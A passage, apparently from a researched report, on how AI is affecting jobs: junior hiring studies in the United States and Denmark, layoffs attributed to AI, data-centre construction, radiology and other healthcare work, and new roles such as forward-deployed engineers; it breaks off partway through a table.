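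However, junior hiring began to fall in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much with a chatbot only months old. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon. They can't test this directly, and point out that the fall may be temporary if managers expected too much of AI. Hiring may already be recovering a little. Revelio Labs, which supplied their data, reports in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that the gap in job adverts between the most and least exposed occupations was 29 per cent in September, down from 40 per cent in July.

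Danish records show a different result. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. Because Statistics Denmark could link each answer to official records, the economists could compare the pay and hours of chatbot users over time with those of similar non-users.

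Since chatbots appeared, the earnings and hours of users and non-users have moved together so closely that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of chatbot use above 2 per cent in either direction. This holds even for people who use chatbots every day or say they save more than an hour a day. Users earned more than non-users, by about 9 per cent where the employer encouraged use and 4 per cent where it did not, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed.

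Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which suggests that adoption was not the cause. If the American pattern also appeared in firms that had not adopted AI, general caution about hiring might be one of its causes.

The content of jobs did change. About 8 per cent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, and the share was 17 per cent where employers promoted it. The new tasks included drafting content, checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Some 85 per cent of users said they spent the time saved on other parts of their job. These findings fit the specialisation and broadening views, though workers' own accounts of how they spend their time may be unreliable.

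Some chatbot users also moved to a different occupation, especially into IT support and office work, which require no licence. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have let people do work they had not trained for, or people in a new job may find a chatbot more useful. The survey didn't record when each person started using one, so it is unclear whether the chatbot use or the move came first.

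### Comparing firms with the whole economy

Understanding what a comparison between firms can measure makes the American and Danish results easier to reconcile. Suppose an economy has two firms with 100 junior workers each, and only one adopts AI.

| What happens | Adopter | Other firm | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| The adopter cuts 10 posts | 90 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
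| The adopter cuts 10 posts and the other firm hires those people | 90 | 110 | 20 | 200 |
| Both firms cut 10 posts because they expect AI to do the work | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

Comparing firms shows how they differ, but not how employment changed across all of them. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, and both pairs of economists acknowledge it. The 9 per cent fall in junior employment at American adopters might mean that juniors moved to other firms and no jobs were lost overall. The absence of a gap in Denmark might mean that every employer became cautious at once, as Hosseini and Lichtinger think some American firms did, so that jobs were lost without creating a difference between firms.

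Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this is unlikely in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20 per cent share of the country's hours and earnings, and almost none of the workers who did not use chatbots thought that chatbots had affected their pay. This is reassuring about total employment but less so about young workers, whose jobs could decline while older colleagues worked more hours to make up the difference.

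The two studies also define adoption differently. Most Danish employers in these occupations had taken some step to promote chatbots, but allowing staff to use one is a much smaller commitment than recruiting specialists to rebuild the firm's work around AI. Timing is less likely to explain the different results, since the American gap had already reached 9 per cent by about the middle of 2024 and the Danish data run to that December. The Danish data predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

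Even if the American result is correct, it implies only a modest loss of junior jobs across the economy. Adopters have about 16 per cent of all jobs. If they have the same share of junior jobs, a 9 per cent fall among adopters removes about 1.4 per cent of all junior jobs.

### A few tasks or all of them

An occupation's average exposure to AI may also be a poor predictor of what happens to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied AI adoption by American firms between 2010 and 2023. They used a language model to find AI projects described in employees' résumés, then matched each project to the tasks it could do. This gave them a separate measure of exposure for each firm.

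Hampole and colleagues found that demand for workers fell as average exposure to AI rose, but that for a given average it held up better where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of five equal tasks, and AI can do a fifth of the work in both. In one job AI does all of a single task, so the worker can spend the freed hours on the other four, which AI does not do. In the other, AI does a fifth of every task, so the worker has no untouched task to move to.

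They also found that firms that used AI became more productive and expanded. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, demand for exposed work fell, but growth elsewhere in the firm offset the fall, so total headcount changed little. The outcome depends heavily on whether customers buy more as costs fall, as in the accounts office.

This is the best support in the employment data for the specialisation view, because the workers who do well are those with other tasks to concentrate on. But the study period ends in 2023, so most of the projects involved older kinds of AI, which typically did one task. A system that predicts which customers will leave takes over a single task from a marketing analyst, whereas a language model can help with nearly all of them. If AI's abilities keep spreading across tasks, fewer jobs will have their exposure concentrated in a few tasks, which is what protected people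 in the past.

### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracked the share of American workers in each occupation after November 2022 to look for AI's effects across the whole workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the shares of the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings, which worked with the Lab, reported in 2025 that the mix of occupations was broadly stable after 33 months. In early 2026 the Lab still found the mix stable and called anxiety about AI's effect on jobs "largely speculative", according to Fortune (2026).

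This is consistent with the ADP study, which also found no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The affected group is therefore under 6 per cent of employees, and a 19 per cent shortfall in that group is about 1 per cent of all jobs. A change of that size, spread over three and a half years and hundreds of occupations, would be hard to tell from ordinary turnover.

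The occupational mix could also stay the same even if the tasks in each job changed a great deal or every occupation shrank at the same rate. The Lab's result is strong evidence against mass displacement in particular occupations so far, but it provides little evidence about new tasks or first jobs.

Older public data are consistent with the Lab's findings. According to Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found in a national household survey that unemployment rose less in occupations with more exposure to AI. That survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so it can't be used to reliably track young workers in particular occupations.

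### Jobs and unemployment in November 2026

The latest national figures are weak but not disastrous. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent. It was 4.4 per cent in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

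Employment and unemployment can fall together because the figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, and because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November. That is about 0.1 per cent of a labour force of some 170 million, so people leaving it could account for the whole fall in unemployment.

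Stalled hiring and low unemployment are both weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, though supporters of the displacement view can cite the first and their opponents the second. The margin of error on a monthly change in payrolls is more than 100,000 jobs either way. Unemployment can also be low while the job market is poor for newcomers, because a graduate who goes back to college instead of looking for work is not counted as unemployed.

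Comparing industries gives better evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs find weaker job growth and higher unemployment in non-manufacturing industries that use more AI. They see the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that by late October a Goldman memo said the effects had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

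Comparing industries has the same weakness as comparing occupations. AI use is highest in computing and publishing, at over 60 per cent of workplaces compared with 25 per cent nationally. Computing firms were also among those that hired most heavily during the pandemic, so some would probably have cut back anyway.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count is hard to interpret because it depends on what companies choose to announce.

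Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 can present the correction as a sign that the firm is modern, which critics call "AI washing". Other companies have reasons to play down AI's role, since staff and politicians may object to replacing people with machines. Amazon has announced more than 30,000 job cuts since October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to Fortune. A count based on companies' stated reasons would leave out all of those cuts, whether or not AI contributed to them.

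The monthly totals also change in ways that AI's capabilities cannot explain. In May 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI, about 40 per cent of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, as Lichtenberg notes. AI models improved over those months, so their ability to replace workers can hardly have fallen by 97 per cent. A few large announcements, or a change in which explanation is fashionable, could easily produce such a drop. By October, employers were more likely to cite market and economic conditions than AI for their 2026 cuts.

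A firm may also dismiss people because of AI without using AI to replace them. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has argued that companies are moving money from these roles to AI whether or not it does the work. Worldwide investment connected to AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can truthfully cite AI as the cause, even if AI cannot do their jobs.

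The most important omission from counts of layoffs attributed to AI is reduced hiring. The ADP and LinkedIn studies both found that junior employment fell because firms hired fewer people. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the average rate of announced layoffs. The counts could therefore overstate the layoffs that companies attribute to AI and still understate AI's effect on employment.

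### Data centres and electricians

The best evidence that AI has created jobs comes from construction. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 higher than if it had followed the broader construction trend since 2022. Their estimate in June was 212,000. In November, specialist trade contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Not all of these 15,300 jobs depend on data centres, but without them total payrolls would have fallen by about 21,000 instead of 6,000.

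The 208,000 layoffs and the 319,000 construction jobs are different kinds of figures, so subtracting one from the other does not give AI's net effect on employment. The layoffs are a running total over three and a half years, and many of those people have probably found other work. The construction figure is an estimate of how many more people are working now, relative to other construction, so it could rise if housebuilding slumped while work on data centres held steady. If Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs lost each month is right and losses continue at that pace, they would reach 319,000 in 29 months.

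The two kinds of job also last for different lengths of time. A data centre needs many people to build it and few to run it, so the construction jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new data centres. Lichtenberg describes AI so far as an investment boom more than a productivity revolution, and investment booms can end suddenly. But the layoffs might also slow if companies spent less on AI.

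Nearly all of this construction work is in existing occupations, such as electrician, so in Autor and colleagues' terms it is more work rather than new work. Historically, each decade's new job titles have come to employ a little under 4 per cent of workers. If data-centre construction followed that average, fewer than 13,000 of the 319,000 jobs would be in new titles after a decade (319,000 × 0.04 ≈ 12,800). The true number is probably lower because new titles have been scarce in construction since 1980.

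Some specialised job titles may still emerge, as "solar electrician" did, because data centres need high-voltage supplies and liquid cooling. Until then, the main benefit for electricians is likely to be higher pay and steadier work. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so employers can't quickly train enough people to meet a surge in demand, and qualified electricians can charge more while the surge lasts.

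## Healthcare jobs under AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than people within five years, or ten at most. Hinton has since said his forecast was only about analysing images, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

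Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to do, but the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on how many scans doctors order and who pays for them.

### Radiologists since 2016

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown, but only slightly relative to the population. The number treating patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale estimate that the number in practice grew by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Population growth offset most of that increase, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from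 11.1 to 11.5.

The number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 a specialist recruitment site counted 7,469 open posts, roughly one for every five radiologists, although some posts may appear in several adverts.

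Britain is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which the leader of every department answered, puts the shortfall at 32 per cent, or 2,313 full-time consultants (senior specialists). Complex scans in England increased by 9 per cent in the latest year, while the number of consultants in the UK grew by 4.3 per cent. The College, which represents radiologists, measures the shortfall against its own standard of adequate staffing, not by counting vacancies. In 2025, 38 per cent of departments had a hiring freeze.

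Following Hinton's advice would have made these shortages worse. A radiologist takes five or six years to train, so if American hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, the first missing group would have qualified in about 2021. At roughly today's 1,200 training posts a year, the country would now have up to 6,000 fewer radiologists, a sixth of the total. The advice may still have some influence. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* reports that applicant numbers have fallen since 2023, though hospitals still filled 97.6 per cent of diagnostic posts in 2026.

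### How radiologists spend their time

The College also asked how British consultants divide their working week.

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Reporting on scans alone | 31% |
| Reporting on scans with trainees present | 17% |
| Team meetings about patients, including preparation | 16% |
| Advising other doctors and checking their requests for scans | 10% |
| Teaching outside reporting sessions | 6% |
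| Professional development, compulsory training and other work | 19% |

Radiologists spend 48 per cent of their week reading and reporting on scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found a lower share, 36 per cent. The time they spend in team meetings has risen by about 60 per cent since 2015, so the job was already moving towards advice before AI had saved them much time.

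AI has still saved British radiologists very little work. Some 58 per cent of radiology departments use it to help interpret scans. Of these, 13 per cent say their workload has fallen as a result, 15 per cent say it has risen, and the rest have noticed no change. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed down reporting on strokes, because the radiologist had to check its findings, often disagreed and then had to explain why in the report. Cancer doctors have gained more from AI that outlines tumours before radiotherapy. Three-quarters of the centres using it say it reduces their workload, according to the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. A doctor can probably check an outline faster than draw one, but has to read a scan again to confirm that it shows no disease.

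The College's figures allow a rough estimate of how much reporting time AI would have to save before Britain had too many radiologists. Britain has about 4,860 full-time consultants, including temporary ones, and by the College's standard needs about 7,180. If AI removes a share *x* of reporting time and everything else stays the same, the number needed falls to 7,180 × (1 − 0.48*x*).

| Share of reporting time that AI removes | Consultants needed | Compared with 4,860 in post |
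|---|---|---|
| None | 7,180 | 2,320 too few |
| Half | 5,460 | 600 too few |
| Two-thirds | 4,880 | about right |
| All | 3,730 | 1,130 too many |

AI would have to remove two-thirds of reporting time to close the staffing gap, and by then the number of scans would have grown. At the recent growth rate of 5.9 per cent a year, the number of complex scans would double in about 12 years, which would cancel the saving from halving the time each one takes. But hospitals may not be willing to pay for all the staff the College thinks they need. If they did not hire beyond today's level, a much smaller time saving could lead to fewer jobs.

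Some radiologists, unlike the average, do little except read scans. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* found that 49 per cent of the posts advertised by American groups owned by private equity were fully remote, compared with 13 per cent at hospital systems. In Britain, 654 consultant radiologists, about a tenth of the total, work mainly for companies that report on scans remotely. These radiologists rarely meet patients or attend a hospital's team meetings, so AI that could report on scans unaided would threaten their jobs first.

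### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce the work of reading scans comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

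| Result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the trial, AI support found more cancers without more false alarms. The 12 per cent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI support was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

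By these figures, screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, but a few might never have caused harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

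An earlier report from the trial found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Standard practice takes 200 readings for every 100 women, so AI-supported screening needed about 112, and roughly 12 women in 100 had a second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so saving more than 50 per cent would require AI to clear some women without any doctor looking at their mammograms. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the Swedish method would save no readings.

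Several Swedish regions have already adopted AI support for mammography screening. Breast radiologists are scarce there, so the immediate effect is likely to be shorter queues rather than dismissals. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists for each mammogram. Germany would have to change this rule before AI could reduce radiologists' work in the same way.

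### What keeps radiologists in work

Growing demand has protected radiologists from labour-saving technology before. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that the use of imaging among insured Americans grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Digital systems had cut the wait for some X-ray reports from 76 hours to 38, which made scans more useful to the doctors who ordered them.

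Some of this demand depends on policy. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* reports that American states that reduced doctors' risk of being sued had less imaging, presumably because doctors had less need to order scans to protect themselves. The Royal College thinks British hospitals do too many scans that don't help the patient. Governments could cut such scans, but an ageing population will probably keep the total rising.

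The tools' limits are likely to ease sooner. Most AI models for radiology answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a nodule. American regulators have cleared more than 700 models, but about 60 per cent cover strokes, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

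More general models could remove much of this problem, and the tools used in mammography have already improved. Between 1998 and 2002, researchers followed 43 American clinics, seven of which adopted an earlier generation of detection software. Those seven did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. The Swedish trial had the opposite result in ordinary screening.

Progress may still be uneven. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography model on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case better software could not find them.

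Even an accurate model needs approval to operate without supervision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires makers of assistive tools to show that they perform as well as existing products. Makers of autonomous tools must also show that the software will reject any image it can't process. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools the FDA has authorised. It can be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and only with good-quality photographs. A company that retrains its model has to apply for approval again, so the tools in hospitals lag behind the best available.

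Payment rules could change much faster than the technology. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram for using detection software. By 2010 doctors used it for roughly three-quarters of American mammograms, although large studies had found no benefit. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. If Medicare paid for readings without a doctor, hospitals might adopt them just as quickly.

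Liability is a stronger barrier, because a faulty model could misdiagnose thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". But the maker of IDx-DR compensates clinics for the device's errors if they use it as instructed. Other companies could do the same for scans once they have enough data to estimate the cost of mistakes. They seem most likely to start with routine screening, since the images are standard, most patients are healthy and the trial evidence is strongest.

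Radiologists who remain responsible for AI's readings must be able to tell when those readings are wrong. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using detection software found about half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while others reading the same films without it found 68 per cent. Many seemed to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that the film was clear. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task they don't understand well enough to check. Trainees learn partly from easy scans, and 55 per cent of British department leaders already worry that outsourcing scans leaves trainees too few suitable ones. Using AI for the easy scans could have the same effect.

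### Transcriptionists, scribes and coders

Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, have had none of this protection. *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*, a careers page that repeats official figures, lists 57,400 of them in 2016 and forecasts a loss of about 2,000 jobs by 2026. By 2024 there were 43,900 left, according to *Medical Transcriptionists*, a similar page. That is a loss of 13,500 jobs, or 24 per cent, nearly seven times the forecast loss for the whole decade.

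Most of that fall probably came from speech recognition and electronic records, which let doctors write notes during or just after an appointment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects a further decline of only 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, with 6,200 openings a year as people leave. Its previous forecast was so inaccurate that this one is little reassurance, especially now that AI can write the notes in addition to transcribing speech.

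Transcribing was easy to separate from the rest of medical care. No law requires a human typist, and insurers pay for the appointment whoever types the notes. The doctor who signs the note was always responsible for it, so hospitals have a liability reason to keep the doctor but not the typist. Software can also write the additional notes that come with more patients.

Scribes, who listen to appointments and write the doctor's notes, are in a similar position. AI note-takers record the conversation and draft the same notes. Where doctors used to type their own, the software may save them time without eliminating any jobs. A hospital that employs scribes can replace them with the software if its drafts are as good and cost less, even if doctors save no time. A trial that measured only doctors' time could therefore find a small benefit while scribes lost most of their work.

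Evidence is mixed on a closely related task, drafting radiology reports. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, says its software saves radiologists close to an hour a shift by writing the conclusions. Of the 11 per cent of British radiology departments that use AI to draft reports, 24 per cent say it has reduced their workload and three-quarters noticed no difference. That 24 per cent is still the best result for any use of AI in the census.

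Medical coders translate diagnoses and treatments into the standard codes that insurers use for billing. Assigning a code to a clear record is easy to check and looks easy to automate, but a coder may also question a doctor about an ambiguous record or defend a rejected claim. Coders who work mainly on disputed cases should keep their jobs longer, as accounting clerks did when software took over filing. Official statistics group coders with other medical records staff and have no separate category for medical scribes, so a fall in the number of either could go unnoticed for years.

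### New work in hospitals

Earlier imaging technology created large occupations. Somebody has to position the patient for an X-ray, choose the settings and limit the radiation. Doctors could have done this themselves, but training other people was cheaper, and a registry has certified American radiographers since 1922. Ultrasound later created the occupation of sonographer. MRI came into hospitals in the early 1980s, and MRI technologists received their own code in the official occupational classification in 2010.

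These are new occupations, with their own training, duties and job market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists radiologic technologists, the American term for radiographers, separately from sonographers. The United States has more than 200,000 radiologic technologists, several times the number of radiologists. The technologists earned a median of $80,110 in 2025, and the Bureau expects employment of radiologic and MRI technologists to grow by 5 per cent by 2035, compared with 3.5 per cent for all occupations.

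Employers can't find enough radiologic technologists. American imaging managers reported vacancy rates of 19.4 per cent for CT staff and 17.4 per cent for MRI staff in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments*. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a region of its size would normally have. Jones runs workforce programmes at a hospital system there and has an interest in attracting trainees, but the national vacancy rates also point to a shortage. AI that helps scanners work faster could increase demand for technologists, because someone still has to position each patient in the machine.

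AI that reads scans can run automatically on images the hospital already has, so it doesn't need an operator the way a scanner does. The new tasks are choosing the software, testing it on local patients and watching for errors. One team can do them for thousands of patients, whereas a technologist has to spend time on each scan.

So far hospitals have mostly given this work to people in existing occupations. *Radiologists aren’t going anywhere*, a summary of a New York Times article, reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology department has a 40-person AI team of scientists, researchers, analysts and engineers. The number of radiologists there has grown by 55 per cent since Hinton's prediction. Radiologists do some of the new work themselves, and the Royal College lists evaluating and overseeing AI among their duties.

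Clinical informatics, the design and use of information systems in patient care, has gone further towards recognition. American medical boards approved it as a subspecialty in 2011, with its own examination. Doctors must already be certified in another specialty, so a clinical informatician is also, for example, a cardiologist or a paediatrician. Nurses can earn their own certificate in informatics and remain registered nurses. Both are specialisations of an existing occupation, and official employment statistics don't count either group separately.

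A chief health AI officer decides which AI systems a hospital buys and how staff may use them. Even if each of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals appointed one, there would be only a sixth as many of these officers as radiologists, and hospitals in the same group would probably share one. The post combines medicine, data science and management, so it is more an expanded senior job than a new occupation.

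| Work | Who does it | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Radiography and sonography | People who train specifically for it | New occupations, from earlier technology |
| Clinical informatics | Doctors with another specialty | Specialisation of doctors |
| Nursing informatics | Registered nurses | Specialisation of nurses |
| Chief health AI officer | Mostly senior doctors and data scientists | Management post |
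| Testing and monitoring hospital AI | Engineers, analysts and radiologists | Possible future occupation |

The best candidate for a new occupation is therefore testing and monitoring hospital AI. Hospitals already employ medical physicists specifically to make sure that scanners and radiation equipment work safely. A similar occupation could develop for AI if regulators or insurers required every hospital to have a qualified person check its models.

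Radiologists are becoming more specialised, but AI is probably not the main reason. The American College of Radiology reports that the average practice grew from 9.7 radiologists in 2014 to 17.9 in 2023 as larger groups bought smaller ones. Radiologists whose practice closed were more likely to work as subspecialists in their next one. This fits Adam Smith's point that specialists need a large enough market to keep them busy. Consolidation has not helped every subspecialty, since the number of paediatric radiologists fell from 2,190 to 2,032 between 2016 and 2023.

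## Enterprise software jobs under AI

Enterprise software companies have been quicker than hospitals to create separate jobs for the work that comes with AI, and people who argue that AI creates new occupations often cite one of these companies, Box.

### Box's thirteen new jobs

More than 100,000 organisations use software from Box, a Californian company, to store and manage documents. The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Kalley Huang, reports that Box has created 13 kinds of job because of AI. They include AI architects, AI solutions managers and AI business automation engineers, who help Box's own staff use the technology. Box expects to employ more than 3,000 people by early 2027, up from 2,900 at the start of 2026.

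Aaron Levie, Box's chief executive, says the company is hiring because customers need help with the AI it sells them, and because AI has made its own staff productive enough to take on work that used to cost too much. For instance, Box has hired people to market its software to particular industries, and Levie says one or two can now "do the work of 10".

The marketing jobs are the strongest part of the case, because nobody at Box had to lose a job to make room for them. If marketing to hospitals would bring in $500,000 a year but take ten people at $100,000 each, Box would not do it. If AI let two people do the same work for $200,000, Box would hire them. But a rival that already employed ten people for this work could dismiss eight of them. The overall effect on jobs depends on how much work companies had left undone because it cost too much.

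On Box's blog, Levie points out that marketing jobs in the United States grew more than fivefold in 50 years, from a few hundred thousand to the low millions, while technology made the work far more efficient. Total American employment roughly doubled over that time, so marketing's share of it rose about two and a half times. Companies also had more products to sell, which may explain the rise just as well as better tools do.

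Huang does not report how many people hold each of the 13 new jobs. If all of Box's expected growth of about 100 people were in these jobs, they would have an average of eight people each. More people could hold them if Box moved existing staff, but the number in older jobs would then have to fall. Box expects its workforce to grow by 3 or 4 per cent in 2026, no faster than the 4 or 5 per cent a year between 2022 and the start of 2026. Its revenue in the latest quarter was 11 per cent higher than a year earlier.

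Some of the new jobs will probably employ only a few people, however many customers Box has. *How One Company Created 13 New Types of Jobs Because of AI* (Low, 2026), which reposts a fuller version of the article, describes a 23-year-old Stanford graduate who tests AI models to help customers choose between them. One test of how well a model reads contracts can serve every customer with contracts to read.

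Levie expects the new jobs to last because each new model behaves differently, and he thinks hiring will level off only when AI stops improving so quickly. But better AI might also do more of the testing. Stephan Meier, who teaches business strategy at Columbia University, told Huang it was unclear whether such jobs would last, though he noted as a precedent that computers had led companies to set up IT departments and appoint chief information officers.

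### What forward-deployed engineers do

One of Box's 13 titles, forward-deployed engineer, has spread throughout the industry. Customers want these engineers inside their organisations because an AI model that performs well in a demonstration still has to work with their records, rules and staff routines. At an insurance company, for example, the engineer might connect a model to the claims database, test it on old claims, decide which cases should go to a person, and fix faults after launch.

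The title "forward deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that began by working mostly for government agencies. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. According to Bregel (2025), Palantir says they still make up about half its workforce. Palantir's current advert for the job, *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, lists designing systems, handling very large data sets, building custom applications and dealing with the customer's technical staff and executives. Palantir prefers applicants who can spend 25 to 50 per cent of their time travelling.

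Monthly adverts for forward deployed engineers rose by more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026). The absolute numbers are small. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed that show 643 adverts in April 2025 and 5,330 in April 2026. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that the data firm Lightcast counted more than 11 times as many adverts between January and August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while adverts for technology jobs in general grew by 13 per cent.

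The April 2026 figure of 5,330 is far above the 72 adverts for prompt engineers that Vu and Oppenlaender found on LinkedIn a year earlier. But it equals only about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million software developers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in the United States in 2024. It may also overstate the number of vacancies, since an employer can advertise one post in several cities. Rediff's *Forward Deployed Engineers In High Demand* (2026) estimates that 500 to 800 posts are open worldwide at any one time.

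Growth in adverts for forward deployed engineers may already be slowing in India, where Indeed has published monthly comparisons. There were 19 times as many adverts in June 2026 as a year earlier, but the multiple fell to nearly 16 in July and a little over six in August, according to IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026). Part of that fall occurred because adverts had begun to multiply in the summer of 2025, so each later month is compared with a higher base. Indeed also says that demand eased after June.

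Lightcast's median advertised salary for the job is more than $188,000, about 30 per cent above the $145,000 for software engineers. Autor and colleagues would expect a premium for scarce new expertise, but these figures don't adjust for experience, and employers rarely offer the job to beginners. Part of the premium may also compensate for unpopular working conditions. Orosz quotes a recruiter who told the Wall Street Journal that perhaps 10 per cent of engineers want such a job, which many see as demanding and less prestigious than building products.

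### Solutions engineers and consultants

Software companies have long employed solutions engineers, who show customers how a product could meet their needs, and implementation consultants, who install and adapt it. In *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hollands (2026) says Palantir renamed its solutions and integration engineers "forward-deployed engineers" in 2011. The company wanted to raise the status of work that engineers tended to look down on.

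Hollands proposes that a new job title is justified if it describes work that would have been unrecognisable five years earlier, and is title inflation if the duties are unchanged. By Hollands's own account of its history, the title failed this test when Palantir introduced it. The work may have changed since, so current job adverts are better evidence of whether it passes now.

The data site Bloomberry analysed 1,000 of them and found that companies use the title for three different jobs.

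| Job behind the title | Share of adverts | Time spent coding |
|---|---|---|
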